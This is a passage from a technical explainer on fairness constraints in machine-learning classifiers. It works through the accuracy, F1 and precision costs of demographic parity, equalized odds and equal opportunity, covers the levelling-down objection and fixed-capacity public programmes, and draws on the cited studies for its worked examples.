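Suppose half the people in each of two new groups, A and B, are positive. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in group A, and rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. It selects 50% of each group, because (0.9 + 0.1)/2 and (0.7 + 0.3)/2 are both 0.5. Demographic parity already holds, so requiring it does not reduce accuracy.

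With a base rate of 50%, a group's accuracy is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. Two groups with this base rate and the same error rates therefore have the same accuracy. If no classifier can exceed 70% accuracy for group B, equalized odds limits group A to 70% as well.

The classifier can reach this point by reversing a random quarter of its decisions in group A. That group's true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and its false positive rate becomes 0.3. Nothing changes in group B.

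| Largest permitted gap | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Overall, equal groups | Overall, A is 90% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 70% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Under equalized odds, a small, poorly predicted minority increases the total accuracy loss, because almost everyone is in group A, whose predictions get worse. The loss is A's share of the population times the 20-point difference in accuracy, or 10 points for equal groups and 18 points when A makes up 90%. Under demographic parity, a small minority instead keeps the total loss down.

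In this example, if both error rates may differ between the groups by up to 0.05, group A's accuracy can be up to 5 points higher than group B's. Each percentage point of permitted gap therefore recovers one point of accuracy in group A. For the general case, *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (2024) gives an upper bound on accuracy at each permitted gap.

### Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement

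Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups but allows false positive rates to differ. Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the highest accuracy achievable under equal opportunity is at least as high as under equalized odds.

In the example with groups of equal size, the best common true positive rate is 0.7. The classifier reaches this rate by randomly rejecting two-ninths of the people it would have selected in group A. This also removes some false positives, so accuracy in group A falls only to 81.1%. Overall accuracy is 75.6%, a loss of 4.4 points instead of 10.

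When group A makes up 90% of the population, the classifier loses less accuracy by raising group B's true positive rate to 0.9 than by lowering group A's. It does this by also selecting a random two-thirds of the group B members it would have rejected. Accuracy in group B falls from 70% to 56.7%, but overall accuracy falls by only 1.3 points, compared with 18 under equalized odds.

These figures assume that the decision-maker has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. With continuous scores, equal opportunity needs one fixed threshold per group and no randomness. Zeng and colleagues derived the thresholds in the same way as for demographic parity. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the whole population who are positive members of groups 1 and 0. Selecting a person with score η changes the gap in true positive rates in proportion to η/q₁ or η/q₀, so the best thresholds are

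T₁ = 1/(2 − t/q₁) and T₀ = 1/(2 + t/q₀)

where t is again the accuracy lost per point of gap closed. In case 2, q₁ is 0.25 and q₀ is 0.125. The true positive rates are equal when t = 0.125, which gives thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3. Demographic parity gave the same two thresholds and the same loss of 4.2 points, so equal opportunity is not always cheaper than demographic parity. The false positive rates still differ, at 11% and 26%. Equalizing those too raises the loss to 7.7 points.

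### Unequal predictability and unequal base rates

A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. Hardt and colleagues considered this a major advantage over demographic parity, which rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ.

The table gives the accuracy cost of each criterion in four examples with groups of equal size.

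| Example | Base rates | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction (case 3) | 50% and 25% | 12.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Groups A and B | 50% and 50% | 0 | 4.4 points | 10 points |
| Uniform scores (case 2) | 50% and 25% | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 7.7 points |
| Identical ROC curves | 88% and 12% | 30.9 points | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |

The first two rows show the main causes of lost accuracy. When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity lowers accuracy even if the unconstrained classifier makes no errors. Equalized odds lowers accuracy when outcomes are harder to predict for one group than another, and equal base rates don't prevent this.

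The last row is an exception, based on an example that Hardt and colleagues constructed. A single input follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative cases, in both groups. The input is equally informative about both groups, so they have the same ROC curve. But their base rates differ, so the most accurate classifier selects people whose input is above −1 in the group where 88% are positive and above 1 in the group where 12% are. Its accuracy is 92.0%. Equalized odds requires the same cut-off for both groups, and the best one, 0, gives 84.1%.

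Base rates can therefore affect how much equalized odds reduces accuracy, but only when predictions are imperfect. Demographic parity can also reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal, if outcomes are harder to predict for one group, as in the earlier example of a lender with long credit histories for only one group.

Hardt and colleagues also showed that error rates alone are not enough to determine why a classifier violates equalized odds. The classifier in the example above uses group membership itself as evidence. In their second example, the classifier uses only a variable such as wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. The scores, labels and group memberships have the same joint distribution in both examples, so requiring equalized odds reduces accuracy by the same amount, even though many people would object only to the first classifier.

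### An early study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender broke even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan cost 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning down a good one.

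| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of its profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white people, the majority. The lender could still use that accuracy under equal opportunity to turn away white applicants who would default, but equalized odds made it classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict. It also lent more cautiously under equalized odds, so creditworthy people in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

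These losses are in profit, not accuracy, and they depend on the 82% break-even point. The study is more useful for comparing the criteria than for predicting what a lender would lose today. But the criteria do not always rank in this order, since demographic parity causes no loss in the example with groups A and B.

### Meeting several criteria at once

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) illustrates this with ROC curves. If the groups share a curve, only a random classifier on the diagonal satisfies both criteria. With some slack in the criteria, a useful classifier can come close to satisfying both.

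Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, added predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. Their method searches the groups' ROC hulls for the most accurate set of points that meets every limit, then randomizes some decisions to reach those points. They allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points on each criterion and averaged results over 50 random data splits. ACSIncome is the Folktables income task.

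| | COMPAS, two racial groups | ACSIncome, five racial groups | ACSIncome, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a constraint | 68% | 79% | 79% |
| Accuracy with a method for equalized odds only | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy with all three criteria | 61% | 69% | 75% |
| Best attainable with all three criteria | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Precision gap with equalized odds only | 14 points | 33 points | 10 points |

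The best attainable accuracies come from choosing the points using the test labels, which no real method can do. The new method came within one percentage point of them, so almost all of its loss of 4 to 10 percentage points was unavoidable with those underlying scores. The earlier algorithm of Celis, Huang and colleagues met the same limits on COMPAS, but its accuracy was only 50%.

Most of the accuracy loss on COMPAS came from enforcing predictive parity. A method that targeted only demographic parity was 67% accurate. It left gaps between groups of 6 points in selection rates, 4 in true positive rates and 3 in false positive rates, so it nearly satisfied equalized odds as well. Its precision gap was 15 points. Reducing that gap while keeping the others small lowered accuracy by another 6 points, to 61%.

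If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, the classifier's precision differs between them. Among the people it selects from a group, the odds of being positive equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, the base rates are 52.3% for Black defendants and 38.9% for white defendants. If the true positive rate is twice the false positive rate in both groups, precision is 69% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

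Giving everyone the same decision guarantees a minimum accuracy under the other criteria, but not under predictive parity. Selecting everyone makes each group's precision equal to its base rate, and selecting no one leaves precision undefined.

Jiang and Dobriban's most demanding test on ACSIncome limited the gaps between five racial groups to 10 percentage points in true positive rate, precision, and the share of rejected people who were in fact positive. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, the highest attainable under these limits. The gap in false positive rates, which the test did not limit, grew from 9 points to 57.

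### The levelling-down objection

In the earlier example, equalized odds lowers group A's accuracy from 90% to 70%, but nobody in group B gets a better prediction. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that enforcing group-fairness criteria often causes levelling down, and that this is rarely justified.

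One example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in missed cases remains. The developers could close it by flagging fewer white patients, but that would only cause more missed cancers among white patients.

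A criterion such as equal opportunity does not specify the common rate, so developers usually choose the one that gives the highest accuracy. As the threshold formulas show, this generally means changing the least certain decisions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Studies that report only the size of the gap do not show how each group's results changed.

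The better-served group's loss can help others when the classifier distributes something scarce. If a university has 100 places, rejecting one applicant makes room for another. Flagging fewer white patients for cancer screening frees appointments for Black patients only if screening capacity is limited.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to a debate in political philosophy, in which Derek Parfit and others argued against valuing equality when the only way to reach it is to make the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the decision by the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them.

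A similar problem appeared in a deployed system when Meta, under a legal settlement, changed how it delivers certain advertisements, including job advertisements, to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the measured disparities but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement did not require total views to stay the same. Researchers have also observed levelling down in clinical models.

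The main argument for strict equalized odds is that it gives decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions for the worst-served group. Suppose group B is 10% of the population and a lender raises its accuracy for that group by one point. Without a constraint, overall accuracy rises by 0.1 points. Under equalized odds, group A's accuracy can rise as well, so the overall gain can be a full point. Hardt and colleagues argue that the constraint shifts the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision-maker, who can invest in better data.

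This argument is strongest when the company bears most of the loss and can do something about it. In a hospital, missed cancers would harm patients while they waited for a better model. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that temporary levelling down can sometimes be justified as a way to force change, and compare it to a county in Oregon that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

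Allowing some gap between the groups' error rates, called slack, reduces the accuracy lost by group A, the better-served group. Group A's accuracy is 70% with no slack, 75% with a slack of 0.05, and 90% with a slack of 0.20. However, slack does not improve group B's accuracy, and someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A rule might require a selection rate of at least 30% or a true positive rate of at least 80%. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help satisfy such a rule. On the Adult dataset, raising the minimum selection rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, and then both rose together.

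Case 2 shows how the cost compares with that of demographic parity.

| Rule | Selection rate in group 1 | Selection rate in group 0 | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Equal rates, at the lowest cost | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.2 points |
| At least 33.3% in each group | 50% | 33.3% | 2.8 points |
| At least 50% in each group | 50% | 50% | 6.3 points |

The floor of 33.3% gives group 0 the same selection rate as demographic parity does, but loses less accuracy because it doesn't change decisions for group 1. It also leaves a gap of 16.7 points between the groups. Closing that gap entirely by raising group 0's rate lowers accuracy by 2.1 points more than demographic parity does, because it changes decisions the classifier is more confident about. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found that levelling up usually loses more accuracy than an equality constraint that reaches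 the same gap.

Setting a minimum standard for each group does not make up for a lack of predictive information. Suppose a rule required a true positive rate of at least 0.8 and a false positive rate of at most 0.2 in each group. Group B would need an accuracy of at least 80%, but the best available is 70%, so no choice of thresholds would satisfy the rule.

Collecting more information about the worse-served group can improve predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split differences in error between groups into bias, variance and noise, and recommended collecting data when the cause was a small sample or a missing variable. In case studies of income, mortality and review ratings, they found that collecting data often reduced these differences without lowering accuracy.

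If better data raised group B's true positive rate to 0.8 and lowered its false positive rate to 0.2, equalized odds would reduce accuracy by 5 points instead of 10, assuming groups of equal size. The constrained classifier would then be 80% accurate, as accurate as the unconstrained one was before the data improved. This requires data that better predict group B's outcomes, and some outcomes may remain hard to predict however much data a decision-maker collects.

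## The cost in F1 and in precision for a fixed number of selections

The same constraint can lower accuracy by several points and F1 by very little, or the reverse. Accuracy counts every correct decision equally, while F1 ignores correct rejections, so the classifier with the highest F1 usually selects more people than the most accurate one. If a programme has a fixed number of places, the same classifier is best on accuracy, F1 and precision, but a constraint can reduce accuracy only slightly while reducing precision a lot. In four public programmes of this kind, equalizing true positive rates changed precision by less than one percentage point.

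### Demographic parity measured in F1

In case 2, two groups of equal size have scores uniform on [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], and 37.5% of the population is positive. The most accurate classifier selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, or 25% of the population. The people it selects have an average score of 0.75, so true positives make up 18.75% of the population, and

F1 = 2 × 0.1875 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.600

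Demographic parity moves the thresholds to 2/3 and 1/3, and the classifier then selects a third of each group. The average score of the people selected falls to 0.625, true positives make up 20.8% of the population, and

F1 = 2 × 0.2083 / (0.3333 + 0.375) = 0.588

Accuracy falls from 75.0% to 70.8%, but F1 falls by only 0.012. The unconstrained classifier selects too few people to do well on F1 and misses half of the positives. Parity raises the selection rate in this case, and the gain in recall offsets most of the loss in precision.

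Neither pair of thresholds gives the highest possible F1. The table adds the two classifiers that do, with and without the constraint.

| Classifier | Thresholds in groups 1 and 0 | Selection rates | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, no constraint | 0.500 and 0.500 | 50% and 0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 0.600 | 75.0% |
| Most accurate with parity | 0.667 and 0.333 | 33.3% each | 62.5% | 55.6% | 0.588 | 70.8% |
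| Highest F1, no constraint | 0.333 and 0.333 | 66.7% and 33.3% | 58.3% | 77.8% | 0.667 | 70.8% |
| Highest F1 with parity | 0.431 and 0.216 | 56.9% each | 53.7% | 81.4% | 0.647 | 66.7% |

When both classifiers maximize F1, the parity constraint lowers it from 0.667 to 0.647. But the constrained classifier tuned for F1 still has a higher F1 than the unconstrained one tuned for accuracy, which scores 0.600. Comparing those two would make the parity constraint appear to improve F1, when the whole improvement came from lower thresholds.

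### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of people selected plus the number of actual positives. Selecting one more person with score s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if and only if s is above half the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. In case 2 the threshold is 1/3 and the F1 is 2/3.

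Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 1/2, and it falls as predictions get worse. If a model cannot distinguish between individuals, everyone's score equals the base rate, and selecting everybody maximizes F1. With a base rate of 10%, selecting everybody gives an F1 of 0.18 and an accuracy of 10%, while rejecting everybody gives an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 90%.

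The threshold also depends on who else is in the data. Lipton and colleagues describe a person with a 10% chance of being positive. A classifier that maximizes F1 selects this person if everyone else has a lower chance. It rejects the same person in a large group where everyone else has a 50% chance, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3.

A badly chosen threshold can lower F1 far more than parity does in case 2. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested this on 100,000 synthetic examples with few positives, where the highest possible F1 was 0.675. Without threshold tuning, the best of three kinds of classifier reached 0.580. Tuning only the threshold raised its F1 to 0.675.

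### Rare positives

Selecting a person raises accuracy if their score is above 1/2, and raises F1 if it is above half the current F1. Selecting someone whose score is between these two values therefore raises F1 but lowers accuracy. When positives are rare, F1 is usually low, so this range is wide.

Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 are positive and a classifier selects 25 people, of whom 20 are positive. Its accuracy is 91.5% and its F1 is 40 / 125 = 0.32. It then selects another 100 people, each with a 30% chance of being positive. This adds 30 true positives and 70 false positives, so accuracy falls to 87.5% while F1 rises to 100 / 225 = 0.44. A fairness method that lowers the threshold for one group can also reduce accuracy and raise F1 in this way.

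A constraint can also reduce F1 to zero while barely changing accuracy. Suppose two groups of equal size have uniformly distributed scores, from 0 to 0.6 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.4 in group 0. The most accurate classifier selects the top sixth of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Parity requires one selection in group 0 for each selection in group 1. The highest scorers in the two groups average 0.5 and every other pair averages less, so selecting pairs lowers accuracy. The most accurate classifier under parity therefore selects nobody, and its F1 is zero.

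| | No constraint | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tuned for accuracy | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| F1, tuned for accuracy | 0.275 | 0 |
| F1, tuned for F1 | 0.507 | 0.500 |

The apparent F1 cost is 0.275 or 0.007, depending on whether the classifiers maximize accuracy or F1.

### The best F1 under demographic parity

In *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) found the classifier with the highest F1 among those with equal selection rates. Their method first replaces each person's score with a fair score. It ranks people within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighting each group by its size. In case 2, the score at the 90th percentile is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.45 in group 0, so a person at that percentile in either group gets a fair score of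 0.675. Fair scores are uniform from 0 to 0.75 in both groups.

Any single threshold on the fair scores selects the same share of each group. A threshold of 1/2 gives the most accurate classifier with parity, which here selects the top third of each group. For F1, the threshold θ is the solution to

θ × base rate = average of max(fair score − θ, 0)

and the best F1 is again 2θ. Replacing the fair scores with the original ones gives the equation for the unconstrained problem. In case 2 the equation becomes 0.375θ = (0.75 − θ)² / 1.5. Its solution is θ = 0.3235, so the best F1 with parity is 0.647.

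The same theorem covers balanced accuracy, for which the best threshold is the base rate. In case 2, parity lowers the best balanced accuracy from 72.5% to 70.0%. The proofs assume that the classifier can use group membership and that each group's scores vary continuously over an interval.

Gaucher and colleagues also calculated how much lower F1 is for a classifier with equal selection rates than for the best such classifier. Each decision on which the two differ adds twice the distance between the person's score and their group's threshold to the loss, as it does for accuracy, but the F1 formula then divides the total by the sum of the base rate and the selection rate. If both rates are 5%, the divisor is 0.1, so a departure of the same size lowers F1 ten times as much as accuracy.

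They observed that several fairness studies, including the comparison of mitigation methods by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, report F1 without choosing classifiers to maximize it. A change in F1 in such a study combines the loss caused by the constraint with the effect of selecting more or fewer people.

### Choosing exactly k people

Many programmes cannot choose their selection rate. A clinic with 500 appointments can see 500 patients, whatever the model's threshold. Let r be the share of people selected and b the base rate. If a constraint reduces true positives by a share d of the population while r stays fixed, the losses are:

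- accuracy: 2d
- precision: d / r
- recall: d / b
- F1: 2d / (b + r)

Accuracy falls by 2d because each lost true positive produces two errors, a person wrongly rejected and another wrongly selected. All four measures depend only on the number of true positives, so they rank classifiers in the same order. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that this holds for any binary loss that is nonzero only for errors.

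The sizes of the losses still differ. The table shows the effect of demographic parity in case 2 for several selection rates, in percentage points (hundredths for F1). The figures also apply to equal opportunity, which requires the same thresholds in this example.

| Share selected | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24.4 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 18.8 |
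| 25% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When 1% of people are selected, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but precision falls from 99.0% to 74.6%, so about a quarter of those selected turn out to be negative. The paper on the fairness toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) therefore reports precision instead of accuracy for low selection rates.

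A programme could instead select more people. In case 2, raising the share selected from 10% to 12.8% would keep the number of true positives unchanged under parity, but more of the people selected would be negative.

Fixed capacity also changes the levelling-down objection, because the places that the better-served group loses go to someone else. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) showed that raising the lowest group's recall as far as possible leads to equal recall. If one group's recall is still higher, moving a place from that group to the lowest one raises the minimum.

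### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four settings where an organisation could help only k people, properties or projects. Three of the settings came from work with government agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a US website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and an imagined programme to help struggling projects.

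| Setting | Outcome predicted | Places (k) | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | jail booking within 12 months | 500 | 12% | white and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | violation within a year | 500 | 43% | neighbourhoods with median incomes above and below $55,000 |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | pupil does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | pupils who are old for their grade, and others |
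| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | schools with high and lower poverty |

The researchers aimed for equal recall, also called equal opportunity, and used a separate threshold for each group. Lowering a group's threshold never reduces its recall, so they could adjust the split of the k places between the groups until recall was equal.

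They tested this on later cohorts, as a working programme would have to. They trained models on one cohort, then used a second, later cohort to choose a model and decide how many places each group should get. They retrained the chosen model with the newer data and applied the same number of places per group to a third cohort, whose outcomes they had not used in making these choices. They repeated this over 5 to 10 test cohorts in each setting.

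Before the adjustment, recall disparities were large in every setting, ranging from 50% higher recall for white people in the mental health data to as much as 250% among pupils in El Salvador. The adjustment substantially reduced these disparities. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

| Setting | Test cohorts | p-value for the change in precision |
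|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach | 10 | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections | 9 | 0.47 |
| Dropout prevention | 5 | 0.71 |
| School crowdfunding | 10 | 0.83 |

With so few cohorts, a high p-value is weak evidence that the true difference is zero. The size of the change is more informative. Precision changed by at most one point, which is 5 of the 500 people in the outreach programme or 100 of the 10,000 pupils.

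In one test period of the mental health data, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest of them would not have eliminated the problem. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, which used the same two measures, found that improving fairness by selecting among existing models generally required considerable losses of precision.

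Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This did not improve precision, and it was worse at equalizing recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort. The researchers suspected that it overfitted to the small group. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, the method did as well as the single model.

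### How a large disparity can cost little

As with demographic parity, the first few selections moved between groups barely lower precision and F1, because the people who gain and lose places have nearly the same score. Later moves lower them more.

Suppose a programme has 500 places and selects 250 true positives, 150 in group A and 100 in group B. The groups contain equally many positives, so recall is 50% higher in A. Moving 55 places from A to B might raise A's threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 and lower B's from 0.45 to 0.40. Group A would lose about 26 true positives and group B would gain about 23, leaving roughly 124 and 123. The total would fall by fewer than 3, lowering precision by 0.55 percentage points. In this hypothetical case, a large gap in recall can close with a loss similar to the one the study found.

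This works only if group B has enough people just below the original threshold. In case 2, where 1% of people are selected, the threshold starts near 1 and nobody in group 0 scores above 0.5. Each exchange then replaces someone who is nearly certain to be positive with someone who has at most a 50% chance of being positive.

Rodolfa and colleagues proposed two explanations for their result and left testing both to future work. The first is that places were scarce. When a programme has few places, the score threshold is high and many positives score close to it, so a small change in the threshold changes recall a lot. With more places, the threshold would fall to scores where positives are sparser, and equalizing recall would take larger changes. The second is that the models predicted outcomes well enough in every group. If the data were much less informative about one group, equalizing recall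 would take larger adjustments and bring in more false positives.

Their own results do not clearly support the first explanation. In the mental health data, they varied the number of places and found almost identical precision with and without the adjustment at every number they tried.

They also noted that the study did not test other fairness criteria, several criteria at once, or intersections such as race and sex. It measured decisions, not the longer-term outcomes for the people selected, and they added that fairness also depends on how staff act on a model's predictions. Aupperlee (2021), in *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, quotes Ghani as saying, "You actually can get both." The study makes the narrower claim that its four settings are counterexamples to the belief that the trade-off must be large.

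### Do the bounds explain the result?

If a constraint leaves the total number of selections unchanged, it can only swap people in and out. Let p be the share of the population swapped out, which equals the share swapped in. Goethals and colleagues showed that the loss is at most p times a constant that depends on the performance measure. The share p cannot exceed r, the share of people originally selected, or 1 − r, the share originally rejected. If places move only between the smallest group and everyone else, p also cannot exceed that group's share of the population. A programme that selects few people or nearly everyone, or one with a very small minority, can therefore lose only a limited amount of accuracy.

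The constant is 1/b for recall and 1/r for precision. Goethals and colleagues give 1 for accuracy, but the correct value is 2, because one swap can produce two errors. The model in case 3 is perfect. If the programme has places for exactly the 37.5% of people who are positive, parity requires swaps equal in number to 6.25% of the population and lowers accuracy by 12.5 points.

Two of the four settings come with approximate cohort sizes, about 300,000 pupils and 4,500 properties, so the bounds are easy to calculate.

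| | Dropout prevention | Housing inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Largest possible accuracy loss | 6.7 points | 22.2 points |
| Largest possible recall loss | 13.3 points | 25.8 points |
| Largest possible precision loss | 100 points | 100 points |
| Accuracy lost if precision falls by 1 point | 0.07 points | 0.22 points |
| Recall lost if precision falls by 1 point | 0.13 points | 0.26 points |

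The bound does not explain the near-zero change in precision. When few people are selected, its limit for precision is r × 1/r = 1, or 100 percentage points, which any change in precision would satisfy. Even for accuracy, the bound allows a loss about 100 times as large as the observed limit.

Comparison with random selection gives a tighter limit on the loss of precision. Selecting people at random gives every group the same expected recall, with precision equal to the base rate, so the best classifier with equal recall must be at least that precise. The models for housing, pupils and crowdfunding had about twice the base-rate precision, so equal recall could have lowered precision by up to roughly 43 points in housing and 25 in the other two. The actual change was under one point, which the fixed number of places did not guarantee.

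### Six datasets at every selection rate

Goethals and colleagues measured the cost directly on six datasets. Four are tabular: Adult, COMPAS, Law School and a 2001 Dutch census used to predict who has a high-level occupation. The other two contain images. The model predicts whether a celebrity is wearing earrings in CelebA, and whether a photographed skin lesion is cancerous in Fitzpatrick17k. For each selection rate from 1% to 100%, the researchers compared the highest-scoring people overall with the selection that met the constraint. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

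| Dataset | Difference in base rates | Precision, demographic parity | Precision, equal opportunity | Accuracy, demographic parity | Accuracy, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 24.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Dutch census | 29.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Law School | 19.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 29.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
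| Fitzpatrick17k | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Equal opportunity reduces precision less than demographic parity does on every dataset, and its average reduction is at most 1.4 points. The choice of criterion may therefore partly explain the result in the four public programmes, which equalized recall rather than selection rates. The loss at some selection rates is larger than the averages, partly because the averages include rates near 100%, where almost nobody is left to swap.

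Fairness constraints reduced precision most at low selection rates on four of the six datasets. The loss peaked at medium rates on the Dutch census and at high rates on Law School. A low selection rate alone therefore does not keep the loss small. Goethals and colleagues found negligible losses at very low selection rates only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model predicted well. The dropout and housing programmes met both conditions, with base rates of 25% and 43% and places for 3.3% and 11.1%. About 75,000 pupils were likely to leave school and only 10,000 could get help, so the model could probably find enough high-risk pupils in both groups.

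The researchers then altered the Adult data one feature at a time. The cost fell when they made the base rates more similar, especially for demographic parity, and when they shrank the disadvantaged group. It also fell when they added noise to everyone's data, because the model then had less accuracy to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data raised the cost, especially for equal opportunity. This last result supports Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's second explanation.

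### When one group is much harder to predict

Equal opportunity can greatly reduce the number of true positives when a model has far more information about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon showed that, in this case, the ratio of true positives without the constraint to true positives with it can grow without bound.

Suppose there are 100 places for 100,000 people in two equal groups, and 10% of each group is positive. The records for group A identify every positive case, but those for group B contain no useful information, so everyone in B scores 10%.

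| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| Equal opportunity | about 9 | about 91 | 18% |

Selections from group B are positive only a tenth as often as selections from group A, so B needs ten times as many to have the same recall. If only 1% of each group were positive, B would need 100 times as many, and precision would fall to 2%. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved more generally that if the groups have equal base rates and the model finds more high-risk people in one of them, equal opportunity gives the other group at least as high a selection rate. Equal opportunity can then be stricter than demographic parity.

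Two weaker criteria limit the loss. Achievable equal opportunity compares each group's true positives with the number the group would have if it received every place. With m groups, the programme keeps at least 1/m of the true positives it would find without a constraint. Proportional fairness maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the groups' true positives per head, weighted by group size. With two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, the programme keeps at least half of the true positives it would find without a constraint. In the example, both criteria give each group 50 places, and precision is 55%.

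## Methods of enforcing a constraint and the loss each adds

Developers can enforce a constraint by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). The simplest approach is to take the most accurate model available and set a separate threshold for each group, and on tabular data this has done at least as well as the others. But the classifier must be allowed to use group membership, and US lenders, for example, generally may not consider an applicant's race.

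*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, by Wang, He and colleagues, cites a survey that counted 341 fair learning algorithms. The paper distinguishes the performance of such algorithms from the limit that no model can pass, written here as F(r).

### Reweighting

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed reweighting in 2012. The method starts with labelled training data that include group membership, and gives each example a weight that depends on its group and label:

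weight(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the weighted data. If it misclassifies an example with a weight of 1.4, that counts as 1.4 errors. In the example of the lender with 1,000 applicants, the weights are:

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
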